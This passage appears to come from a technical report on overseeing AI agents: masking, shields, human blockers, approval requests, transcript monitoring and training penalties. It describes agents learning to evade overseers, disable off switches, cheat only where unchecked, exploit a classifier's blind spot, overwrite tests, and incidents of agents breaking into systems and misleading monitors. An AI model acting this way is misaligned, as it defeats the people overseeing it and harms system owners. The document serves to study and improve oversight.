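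The block-only result is easy to explain, because the agent never received a bad reward for an unsafe turn. The informed agents' results are more puzzling, but Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the timing of the penalty may be responsible. An unshielded agent loses 100 when it crashes, while an informed agent loses 100 for a turn that might lead to a crash several moves later, which makes it harder to learn what the penalty is for. Another likely reason is that a shielded snake rarely comes within one move of crashing, so it gets little practice at escaping.

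### Removing the mask in a harvesting game

Huang and Ontañón's result looks more encouraging. Their agents played a simplified strategy game in which a worker gathers resources and carries them to a base, earning 1 point for each pick-up and each delivery. To give a unit an order, the agent has to name the map square the unit is on. Usually only two squares hold a unit it can use, so a random choice is valid one time in 8 on a 4 × 4 map, but only one time in 288 on a 24 × 24 map.

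One group of agents trained with a mask that limited them to valid units. Another trained without a mask and received a penalty of 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid action. The researchers also tested the agents from the first group with the mask removed. The table shows average scores, where 40 counts as solving the task.

| Map | Mask on | Mask removed | Best score with any penalty | Invalid unit choices per game, mask removed |
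|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.00 | 33.53 | 40.00 | 64 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.00 | 25.93 | 0.50 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.00 | 17.32 | 1.00 | 165 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.00 | 17.37 | 0.50 | 150 |

Penalties worked only on the smallest map, and even there a penalty of 1 left the agent with a score of 0. On the larger maps, most penalized agents stopped making invalid choices but hardly ever harvested anything. They had to find a rare valid action by chance before they could earn any reward, and a large penalty discouraged them from trying. This is a more general problem with penalties, which also suppress permitted actions. On the 10 × 10 map, penalized agents took 1.6% to 3.4% of the training time to get their first point, compared with 0.05% for masked agents.

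Without their masks, the masked agents kept some of their skill and, as Huang and Ontañón point out, still did much better than the penalized agents. But the last column shows that they had not learned the rule. A game lasts at most 200 steps, so on the largest map, at least three quarters of the agent's choices were invalid.

The two experiments therefore agree about what an agent learns from a mask, but a forbidden action has worse consequences in Snake, where one unsafe turn can lose the game. In the harvesting game, an order to an empty square only wastes a step, so an agent that wastes three quarters of its steps can still collect some resources. If a single invalid order had ended the harvesting game, the same agents would have scored close to zero.

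The two games also block actions for different reasons. In the harvesting game, an order to an empty square is meaningless under the rules, so the agent gains nothing by giving one and the developers can leave the mask on permanently. An unsafe turn in Snake is a real move that may bring the agent closer to winning. Overwriting a test is more like the unsafe turn, because the agent can carry it out and it earns the agent reward.

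Huang and Ontañón also tried a variant that does lower the scores of masked actions. The agent chooses with the mask, but the program computes the update as if there had been no mask. These agents scored about as well as the others, but their policies changed much more sharply between updates. On the largest map, they took 49% of the training time to solve the task instead of 18%. The researchers did not test this variant with the mask removed, so it is unclear whether the agents learned to avoid invalid orders.

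### When training rewards an agent for avoiding overrides

An agent might also learn to get around a block. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, worked out which training methods encourage this. Researchers usually describe an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, the rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Langlois and Everitt add P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a actually runs in state s when the agent's policy is π. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process.

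P_A equals π when nothing interferes, and is the masked policy given earlier when a mask is applied. It can also describe a supervisor who stops a robot, a damaged motor that sometimes fails, or an overseer who inspects the whole policy before deciding what to allow.

Some training methods, such as evolution strategies, which try random variations of a policy, select policies only by the total reward they earn. An override usually lowers the reward, so these methods favor policies that avoid overrides. An agent can avoid them by moving to a state where the overseer doesn't intervene or by behaving in a way that doesn't trigger the overseer.

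Q-learning is different. Its estimates converge to the solution of this equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

Here R(s, a) is the reward when action a runs in state s, γ discounts later rewards, E is an average over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available there. P_A doesn't appear in the equation, so the equation's solution is the best policy for a world without overrides, and the agent acts as though nobody will interfere. This is the paper's main result, and its proof is one line because the equation is the same as for an ordinary Markov decision process.

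#### A robot in two halls

An invented example shows the difference. A delivery robot starts in a hall monitored by a camera. It can take a marked path for a reward of 6 or cut through a crowd for a reward of 10. It can also drive to a second hall, which has the same two routes but no camera, though the move subtracts 1 from its total reward. An overseer watches the camera feed and stops 90% of the robot's attempts to cut through the crowd in the first hall. A stopped robot earns 0. Later rewards count as much as immediate ones.

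| Choice in the first hall | Average reward received | Q-learning's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Take the marked path | 6 | 6 |
| Cut through the crowd | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 | 10 |
| Drive to the second hall, then cut through the crowd | −1 + 10 = 9 | −1 + 10 = 9 |

A method that maximizes the reward received will send the robot to the second hall, where the overseer can't see it. Q-learning will make the robot keep trying the route through the crowd in the first hall. When the overseer steps in, the program records that the robot stopped and updates its estimate for stopping. It updates the estimate for the crowd route only when the robot takes that route, and then the reward is 10.

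The Q-learning robot earns an average reward of 1 and does not evade the overseer. It is still unsafe, because it would drive through the crowd every time if the overseer left.

The result also depends on the program recording the action that ran rather than the action the agent chose. If it records "cut through the crowd" with the 0 the robot earned after the overseer stopped it, the estimate for that route falls to 1 and Q-learning sends the robot to the second hall as well. Langlois and Everitt make the same point about their experiments. When the program records an override this way, the override becomes part of the agent's environment, and the agent learns to plan around it.

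The proof also requires the agent to keep taking every action in every state. If the overseer stopped every attempt, the robot would never take the crowd route in the first hall, and its estimate for that route would stay at its starting value. If that value were 0, the robot would go to the second hall, since 9 would be its highest estimate. A perfect block can therefore remove the property that makes Q-learning easy to oversee. Langlois and Everitt note that once something modifies an agent's actions, there is no general guarantee that it will try all of them.

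#### Experiments with overseers and off switches

Langlois and Everitt tested four algorithms in a small environment where the agent first chooses between doing a task in reality and doing it in a simulation. Doing the task honestly earns 2 points in reality and 0 in the simulation. Exploiting a flaw in the scoring earns one point more in either place. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation and aborts the real task if the policy would cheat there. The agent loses 3 points when the task is aborted. In 10% of cases, the environment reverses the agent's first choice.

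The Q-learning agent chose reality and tried to cheat in both the simulation and the real task, so the supervisor kept catching it. The evolution strategy agent also chose reality, but it worked honestly in the simulation and cheated in the real task. This policy earns an average of 2.7 per run, compared with 1.8 for honest work in reality and −2.6 for the Q-learning policy. For each algorithm, all 100 training runs ended with the same policy. Langlois and Everitt consider the Q-learning agent arguably preferable despite its low reward, because its cheating is obvious to the supervisor, who can then fix the scoring.

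The other two algorithms were versions of Sarsa, which is similar to standard Q-learning but values the next state by the action that comes next rather than the best action available there. One version uses the action that the current policy would choose, so it ignores overrides just as Q-learning does. The other uses the action that was actually executed, so it takes future overrides into account but not the one about to happen. In the experiment, this second version moved to the simulation, where nobody was checking, and cheated there.

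This work builds on research into interruptibility, which means that training gives an agent no reason to stop people from interrupting it. Orseau and Armstrong had already shown, as Langlois and Everitt recount, that interruptions that temporarily replace the agent's policy don't affect what Q-learning learns, but do affect what ordinary Sarsa learns. Langlois and Everitt extended the Q-learning result to any kind of modification. In a test with an off switch, the Q-learning agent left the switch alone, while the agent trained with the evolution strategy learned to disable it.

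Ignoring interference has a drawback. In another test, the agent could drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves were random. The algorithms that left the off switch alone all drank the whisky, because they ignored how drinking would disrupt their later moves, just as they ignored the supervisor's interference.

### A person blocking actions during training

When there is no model from which to compute a shield, a person can decide what to block. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent learn to play slowed-down Atari games for about four and a half hours. When the agent was about to do something the researchers had defined as a catastrophe, the person blocked the action, a safe one replaced it, and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's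 decisions. It oversaw the agent at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours, with a threshold that favored false alarms over misses.

The catastrophes were simple, and a last-moment correction could prevent them. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was the agent shooting its own defensive barriers. The agent learned to play both games well without causing any catastrophes, while agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained on, including one previously trained with rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

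Saunders and colleagues compared this with an agent that still received the penalties but was no longer blocked after the initial period of human oversight. In Pong, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain from the rest of the game. This agent caused far fewer catastrophes than one without oversight, but it never stopped causing them.

To find out why, the researchers counted how often the blocked Pong agent still attempted a catastrophe. Late in training, it did so about once in 80 games. Making the agent always pick its most probable action didn't help on its own. Stopping the weight updates lowered the rate, and doing both brought it to zero. They concluded that the cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it learned earlier as it trains on new examples. When an agent avoids the forbidden zone, it doesn't receive the penalty, so its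 new training examples don't include it. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

In Snake, agents learned more from real collisions than from training behind a shield. Neither kind of training made the shield unnecessary, though, since even the agent trained without one won more games with one.

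#### The failure in Road Runner

In Road Runner, the player runs from a coyote, and the researchers counted losing a life on the first level as a catastrophe. A flaw in the game rewards this, because an agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where it earns more points than it would on the second.

An early version of the Blocker stopped the agent's usual way of dying to earn points, and the death rate stayed low for a long time. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way, which was to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The Blocker did not intervene because the position looked unlike its training examples, and the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight. Random exploration had occasionally led to a death that the Blocker missed, and training reinforced the behavior because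 it earned more points, without the agent setting out to deceive the Blocker. Langlois and Everitt describe this incentive and cite the case as one that their analysis could help to avoid.

The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight, but did not reach the researchers' goal of zero.

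#### The cost of human oversight

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person needs per observation, ρ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which comes to about four and a half hours. The agent attempted catastrophes often because it was new to the game. If it had already learned to avoid them, ρ would have been around 100,000, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. The better an agent behaves, the longer it takes to teach a classifier what its rare bad behavior looks like.

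Later robotics methods get more training data from each intervention. According to the review of earlier work in *UniIntervene++* (2026), RLIF gives the robot a negative reward when a person takes over. Another method, HIL-SERL, stores the person's corrections as demonstrations, so the robot can learn from what the person did as well as from the takeover itself.

### What may carry over to language models

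None of these experiments trained a language model, so we can only infer how their results apply to coding agents. The closest match is probably the post-posed shield that gives a rejected choice the reward of whatever came next. When a tool rejects a language model's request, the model has already written the request, and the attempt continues. The simple policy gradient method described earlier then applies the final reward to everything the model wrote in that attempt, including the rejected request.

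Suppose the coding agent makes 100 attempts at the invoice task under a rule that blocks edits to the test files. In 90 attempts, it starts by repairing the tax function and succeeds in 45. In the other 10, it first tries to overwrite the test. It reads in the refusal message that the tests are correct, which helps it find the bug, and it succeeds in 8. The average reward is 0.53 overall but 0.8 for the attempts that began with a forbidden edit. Training would therefore make the forbidden edit more likely, even though the rule blocked it every time. If the refused attempts succeeded only as often as the others, training would leave the likelihood of the forbidden edit roughly unchanged.

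Developers could avoid this by leaving the refused request out of the update, but the tendency to make it could then survive training, as it does when actions are masked. They could also penalize the request, as the informed shields did.

Policy gradient methods also raise the reward the agent actually receives, so agents trained with them probably have the same incentive to get around an override. The Road Runner agent learned this way. A coding agent blocked from editing tests could special-case the tax function instead.

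A company that blocks test edits during training should therefore keep the rule in the released product. It can also count how often the model still tries to edit tests, as Saunders and colleagues did with attempted catastrophes in Pong. Counting attempts is useful because the number of successful edits will be close to zero as long as the block works, whatever the model has learned.

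## Flagging actions for human review

Rules and classifiers block actions automatically. Flagging sends an action to a person, who may have information the software lacks. But people can read only a small part of what agents do, and they make mistakes too.

Only approval can prevent harm. Someone who reviews a log can at most limit the damage, undo it or make a repeat less likely.

### How an approval request reaches a person

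First, a rule or a detector picks the actions that need approval. A developer might require approval for every use of a tool that cancels orders, or only for actions whose risk score passes a threshold. The program then pauses the agent and puts a request for approval in a queue. In a coding tool, the queue usually holds a single request and the reviewer is the programmer who started the agent. A company that runs many agents may have one shared queue, and has to decide whether reviewers take the oldest or the riskiest request first.

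The developer also has to decide what happens if nobody responds to a review request. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to "fail closed", meaning the action does not run if the review times out. If it ran anyway, the approval step would only log and delay actions that nobody reviewed.

Some systems let the reviewer do more than approve or reject an action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two kinds of approval in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. In the first, the user confirms the proposed action, while in the second, the user can also change its details or add context before it runs. In the invoice project, a programmer could use the second kind to correct the agent's proposed edit.

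People who answer many approval requests tend to stop reading them, a problem researchers call approval fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to supervise the agent while doing their own work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers may also come to trust the agent so much that they stop forming their own view of the task, and that this can happen long before anything visibly goes wrong.

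### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Anthropic measured how well people review permission requests before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior the study measured.

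The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%), including 800 that the testers approved. It allowed 6 that the testers refused.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's blocks would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Willison accepts that the classifier is better than constant approval requests, but notes that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands run.

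The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but the later group may also have contained more careless people from the start, because testers who approve everything without reading reach their fiftieth request sooner. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't compare the same person early and late.

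Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures. Even early in a session, the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. If they had stayed at that rate throughout, they would have refused about 180 dangerous commands instead of 143. So if a company cut its approval requests from 100 a day to 10, its reviewers might still approve most of the dangerous ones.

#### How far the result applies to programmers at work

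With 1,053 testers, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points in either direction. The setting is a larger source of uncertainty. The testers had nothing to lose if a command destroyed the code, because it wasn't theirs. A programmer whose own customer database is at risk might read more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than a programmer with a deadline. The study can't show which effect was larger, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of what programmers catch in their own projects.

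The comparison with the classifier is more reliable, because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands. But Anthropic reported only how many dangerous commands each caught, and a reviewer who refused every request would have scored 100%. The classifier's low rate of false alarms on ordinary tool calls suggests that it didn't reach 89% by refusing too much, but Anthropic gave no false alarm rate for the testers.

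The commands were also clearly dangerous. Someone who approves deleting a whole folder is unlikely to notice an edit that changes an expected total from 120 to 100. Such an edit would not normally reach the classifier at all.

### Approval in ordinary use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. This rate is weak evidence of how carefully they read the requests, because most requests are harmless. If 1% of requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

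Anthropic compares how often users refuse an agent's requests (3%) with how often they reject its plans (39%), which describe what the agent intends to do and can be read before work starts. People evidently push back when they read something they care about, but the two rates measure different things. A user may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design, while a request to run the tests rarely gives anyone a reason to object.

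Users' settings are better evidence that people want fewer permission requests. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that automatically allows some shell commands. 43% of users had a rule that covered a program such as Python, which can run arbitrary code, and another 5% allowed every shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips all permission checks.

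*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) similarly found that weak user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80, the user had switched to automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't give the user enough information to decide. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run.

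A user who approves every request doesn't necessarily trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A product that stops asking after fifty approvals in a row may therefore be relying on approvals from a user who had stopped reading the requests.

#### Harm in real sessions

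Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A language model scored each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

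At a severity of 7 or more, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Manually approved sessions had the higher rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These sessions lack the artificial setting of the tester study, but nobody assigned users to a mode. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so manual sessions may include more work where a mistake would do serious damage.

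The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. Suppose that, out of equal numbers of sessions in the two modes, the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions. Both modes would then have the same number of seriously harmful sessions, 63. Auto mode sessions tend to run longer, so they contain more that could trigger a flag. The comparison fits the tester study's result but would be weak evidence on its own.

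### Making approval requests fewer and clearer

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated what happens when a system sends more actions to a reviewer who gets tired. A language model and fixed rules scored the risk of 125 actions by coding agents, and the system requested approval for every action that scored above a threshold. In one version, the simulated reviewer made no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. After that, reliability fell by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%.

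When the system sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. At the best threshold, it sent 64% of the actions, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. A higher threshold would have let more dangerous actions skip review, and a lower one would have tired the reviewer more.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. An attack that followed 50 harmless actions succeeded 40% of the time when the system sent 88% of routine actions for review, but never when it sent 26%.

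Both results follow from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges, and the study involved no human reviewers. Anthropic's testers started at about 17% rather than 100%, which gives a rough idea of how far the curve is from reality. Still, the simulation shows why a developer can't assume that more approval requests make an agent safer.

Developers can also make each request easier to judge. The filesystem study criticizes requests that show a command without its effect on the user's files. "Delete 412 files, including 3 you changed today" would be easier to assess than a line of shell code. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests drawing attention to important actions, unexpected behavior and the resources the agent used.

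Summaries can mislead reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work by Google DeepMind on attacks that show reviewers harmless-looking summaries. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own. A request should therefore describe the action using facts that the program has checked, without the agent's opinion that the action is safe.

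Some users watch the agent instead of approving each action. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Anthropic's data suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. This may be a better use of their attention, but it works only while they are watching and the agent is slow enough to follow.

### How developers review transcripts afterwards

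Reviewing actions after the fact doesn't make the agent wait, so it can cover far more activity. In an April 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described its system for monitoring its own employees' agents.

In the first stage, language models read samples of the agents' work. One of these monitors checks 25% of the exchanges in which an agent from a widely used internal program takes an action, but only 0.2% of most other traffic that involves tools. Even partial sampling can cover most long sessions, because the monitor reads the prompt, which includes earlier events, along with the agent's latest output. If the system samples exchanges independently, a session with ten exchanges has a 94% chance of at least one check at the 25% rate and a 2% chance at the 0.2% rate.

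This monitor flags about 1% of the traffic it reads. A second stage discards 95% of the flags as likely false alarms, and a summarizing tool then picks out the most worrying of the remaining actions. Researchers read around 50 transcripts a week across the whole system. They report anything serious to colleagues, who may reverse the damage, look for similar cases, add a block or change how the company trains its models. Anthropic did not evaluate how well these follow-up investigations work.

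The system caught several of the most important dangerous actions by Mythos Preview, along with cases of dishonesty that nobody had noticed. But the model also twice accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, and neither case reached a researcher. The first monitor had flagged both, but the second stage probably concentrated on other kinds of risk. In a separate test, Anthropic inserted five transcripts of known misbehavior into a day's traffic, and the second stage passed four of them on. Five transcripts are too few to estimate a rate, but the test checks the second stage, which developers could easily overlook if they measured only the first monitor.

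Review can't catch actions that the monitoring system doesn't record. A security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes another mass deletion of jobs, by an agent working outside the monitoring system. Staff discovered the deletion only through the damage it caused. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check this against.

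### How much a review team can catch

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day and a detector flags 1% of them, or 1,000 actions. A reviewer who handles 200 flags a day has about two and a half minutes for each, and the company would need five reviewers to read them all.

A violation comes to light only if the detector flags it, a person reviews the flag and that person recognizes the problem. Overall detection is therefore

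D = d × s × r

where d is the share of violations that the detector flags, s is the share of those that a person reviews, and r is the share of those that the reviewer recognizes. Each rate applies only to the violations that got through the step before, so multiplying them doesn't require the steps to be independent. If the system monitors only a sample of the traffic, the share it monitors becomes a fourth factor.

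Suppose 100 of the 100,000 actions are violations, and the detector flags 90 of them along with 910 harmless actions. One reviewer who checks 200 of these 1,000 flags at random will see about 18 violations. If the reviewer recognizes 80% of those, the company finds about 14 of the 100 violations. The table below shows results for other hypothetical arrangements.

| Arrangement | d | s | r | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
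| One reviewer, random order | 90% | 20% | 80% | 14% |
| One reviewer, highest scores first | 90% | 67% | 80% | 48% |
| Five reviewers, every flag | 90% | 100% | 80% | 72% |
| Five reviewers, as accurate as Anthropic's testers | 90% | 100% | 13.6% | 12% |
| One reviewer, twice as many flags, random order | 95% | 10% | 80% | 8% |

If 60 of the 90 flagged violations have scores among the 200 highest, as in the second row, sorting the queue more than triples detection without additional reviewers. In the last row, the company lowers the threshold so that the detector flags 2,000 actions, including 95 violations. Detection falls by almost half because the reviewer sees a smaller share of the flags. Sorting would prevent this loss, since the 200 highest scores stay the same when the threshold drops.

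Sorting also makes what people see depend on the detector's scores, so a violation that scores just above the threshold may never reach a reviewer. A company could reserve some of each day's reviews for a random selection of flags to find violations that were ranked too low.

Reviewing the oldest flags first would be worse for a team that can't keep up. With one reviewer, the queue grows by 800 flags a day. The reviewer wouldn't reach an action flagged on day 30 until around day 150, four months after it ran.

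If the same 1,000 flags were approval requests, the 800 actions a day that nobody reviewed would not run. This would prevent any violation from running without review, but it would also hold up more than 700 harmless actions a day. The company would be under pressure to approve faster or to ask less often.

To calculate D, the company has to know how many violations the detector misses, and random checks are a slow way to find out. In the first arrangement, 10 violations remain among 99,000 unflagged actions, or one in 9,900. A reviewer checking only unflagged actions at random would need about 50 days to find one. The company can estimate the number missed much sooner by inserting known violations into the traffic, as Anthropic did with its five transcripts, provided the inserted cases resemble the real ones.

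### Slow and mistaken verdicts

A flag can also come in time and still fail to prevent harm. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives the dates of the alerts:

- On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about agents probing the internal network. Staff traced the activity to the evaluation, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it.
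- On July 5, after an outage, a second alert led staff to take a compromised server offline. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7.
- From July 11 to 13, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems.
- On July 19, another alert revealed suspicious activity, and the next day OpenAI connected it to the break-in.

The detector raised its first alert in time, two weeks before the break-in, but the verdict on that alert was wrong. The July 19 alert came six days after the break-in had ended.

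OpenAI has since made pausing the default when reviewers are unsure. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something concerning, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Before, the evaluation kept running unless somebody decided to stop it. The new rule will interrupt more harmless work, but wrongly pausing an evaluation usually only delays it. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in, though it made this estimate knowing what had happened.

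Reviewers can also get used to dismissing alerts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that people wrongly dismissed some flags from the company's monitors as false positives. These flags concerned flawed training tasks rather than actions by deployed agents, and dismissing them kept the flawed tasks in use longer. Problems were also appearing faster than people could deal with them. A reviewer in the invented company would also be tempted to dismiss flags, since 91% of them are false alarms.

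Companies find some violations only when they search old records. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. The search missed a group of transcripts from evaluations with internet access, and in August staff found a fourth incident among them, from January.

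Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents again and no others of similar severity. Reviewing the flagged transcripts at 200 a day would have taken one person 126 years, so a search this large has to use a model.

But an agent's justifications can mislead the model monitoring it. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read an agent's reasoning, the monitors missed the most serious of the three incidents the company had studied in depth. The agent had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, which led the monitors to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

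Investigating even a single incident closely is expensive. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of AI model credits to examine the agents' behavior in the Hugging Face case, which covered less than three weeks of activity.

### What flagging preserves

Reviewing an action after it has run lets people judge it by its result. If an agent deletes a folder and the project still builds the next day, the reviewer has good evidence that nobody needed the folder. Someone asked to approve the deletion beforehand has to predict this, and if they refuse, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right. Reviewing afterward only has this advantage for effects that show up before the review. The shop in the invoice example might not notice its undercharged orders for months.

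Logging also lets harmless work continue when the detector is wrong. In the invented company, the 910 false alarms take up about 38 hours of reviewers' time each day but don't delay any agent. If the detector blocked actions instead of logging them, it would stop 910 permitted actions. A company can therefore test a new detector by logging its alarms for a few weeks, and use the reviewers' verdicts to decide whether it is accurate enough to block actions.

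As with a block, the agent learns nothing lasting from a flag unless developers train it on the reviewers' verdicts. If they do, they also train it on the reviewers' mistakes. If the reviewers were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, the training data would label about 86% of the violations they saw as acceptable.

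## Penalizing a behavior in training

A penalty changes the model's weights, so it can protect even a shop that runs the coding agent without deny rules and never reads its logs. The amount of protection depends on the size of the penalty and on what else training changes along with the penalized behavior.

### From a verdict to the weights

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, write the penalized reward as

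r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ × c(s, a)

Here r is the ordinary reward, c is the penalty for the action and λ is its weight. For a coding agent, c could be the detector's output, 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The policy gradient step uses r̂ in place of r, so a large enough λ makes detected violations less likely.

In the invoice example, overwriting the test always earned 1 and honest repair earned 0.5 on average. Suppose the detector catches a share t of the overwrites and wrongly marks a share f of the honest repairs. The average rewards become 1 − λt and 0.5 − λf, so training favors honest repair only if

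λ > 0.5 / (t − f)

If a detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%, the penalty weight must be above 0.57. If it caught only 30% of the overwrites, the weight would have to exceed 1.8. A larger penalty can therefore make up for a weak detector, but only if the misses are random and not confined to one way of cheating.

### Why a fixed weight is hard to choose

In a real task, nobody knows in advance how much reward an agent will gain from a violation. Tessler and colleagues trained six simulated robots to move while keeping the average torque on their motors below 25%. They compared several fixed penalty weights with one that was adjusted automatically during training. The table gives the torque and reward for four of the robots.

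| Robot | No penalty | Fixed weight 0.1 | Fixed weight 100 | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94.4 | 32.8%, 16.5 | 2.4%, 11.7 | 24.0%, 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2,989.5 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 13.9%, −2.4 | 26.7%, 1,547.1 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617.1 | 28.5%, 1,151.8 | 30.5%, 119.4 | 24.3%, 606.1 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3,364.1 | 13.6%, 823.5 | 17.8%, 266.1 | 25.2%, 591.6 |

A penalty weight of 0.1 left Swimmer above the limit but was so strong for HalfCheetah that HalfCheetah earned no reward. Even a weight of 100 did not bring Humanoid under the limit. The adjusted weight met the limit or came close in every case, usually with a smaller loss of reward. The exception was Walker2d, which already met the limit without a penalty and lost more than 80% of its reward with the adjusted weight.

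*CSPO* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for the difficulty. With a smooth penalty, the penalized problem usually becomes equivalent to the original only as the penalty weight approaches infinity. In practice, very large weights make the updates noisier and can make the agent overly cautious.

### Raising the weight until violations fall

The alternative is to state a limit and let training find the weight. Let J_R be the policy's average reward, J_C its average rate of violations and ε the highest rate the developers accept. The problem is to maximize J_R while keeping J_C at or below ε. Researchers usually solve it through the Lagrangian, which combines both into one expression:

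L(θ, λ) = J_R(θ) − λ × (J_C(θ) − ε)

Training looks for the weights θ that make L as large as possible and the λ, zero or above, that makes it as small as possible. When violations exceed the limit, the bracket is positive, so a higher λ lowers L. This gives the update rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (Ĉ − ε))

where Ĉ is the violation rate in the latest batch of attempts and η is a step size. The policy takes its usual gradient steps with the current λ, which changes more slowly so that the policy has time to respond.

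Suppose the coding agent overwrites tests in 10% of its attempts, the limit is 1%, η is 1 and the detector is perfect. The weight rises by 0.09 per round and passes 0.5 after six rounds, or sooner if overwriting becomes more common. Overwriting then earns less reward than honest repair and becomes rarer. Once its rate drops below 1%, the weight falls.

The penalty weight can easily overshoot. It keeps rising as long as violations exceed the limit, even if they are already declining, and then keeps falling until they exceed the limit again. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) found in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that these swings cause violations during training. They reduced the swings by making the weight depend on the size of the current excess and how fast it is changing, as well as on the accumulated excess.

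Some limits can't be enforced by any constant weights. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two rooms and as much as possible in the hallway between them. It can stay in a room, but it has to leave the hallway at every step. Choosing at random each time solves the problem, yet no weights single out this policy:

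- If one room has a higher weight, the agent has no reason to visit the other.
- If both weights are equal and low, it returns to the hallway at every chance and spends only half its time in the rooms.
- If both are equal and high, it settles in one room.
- At the point in between, every policy earns the same.

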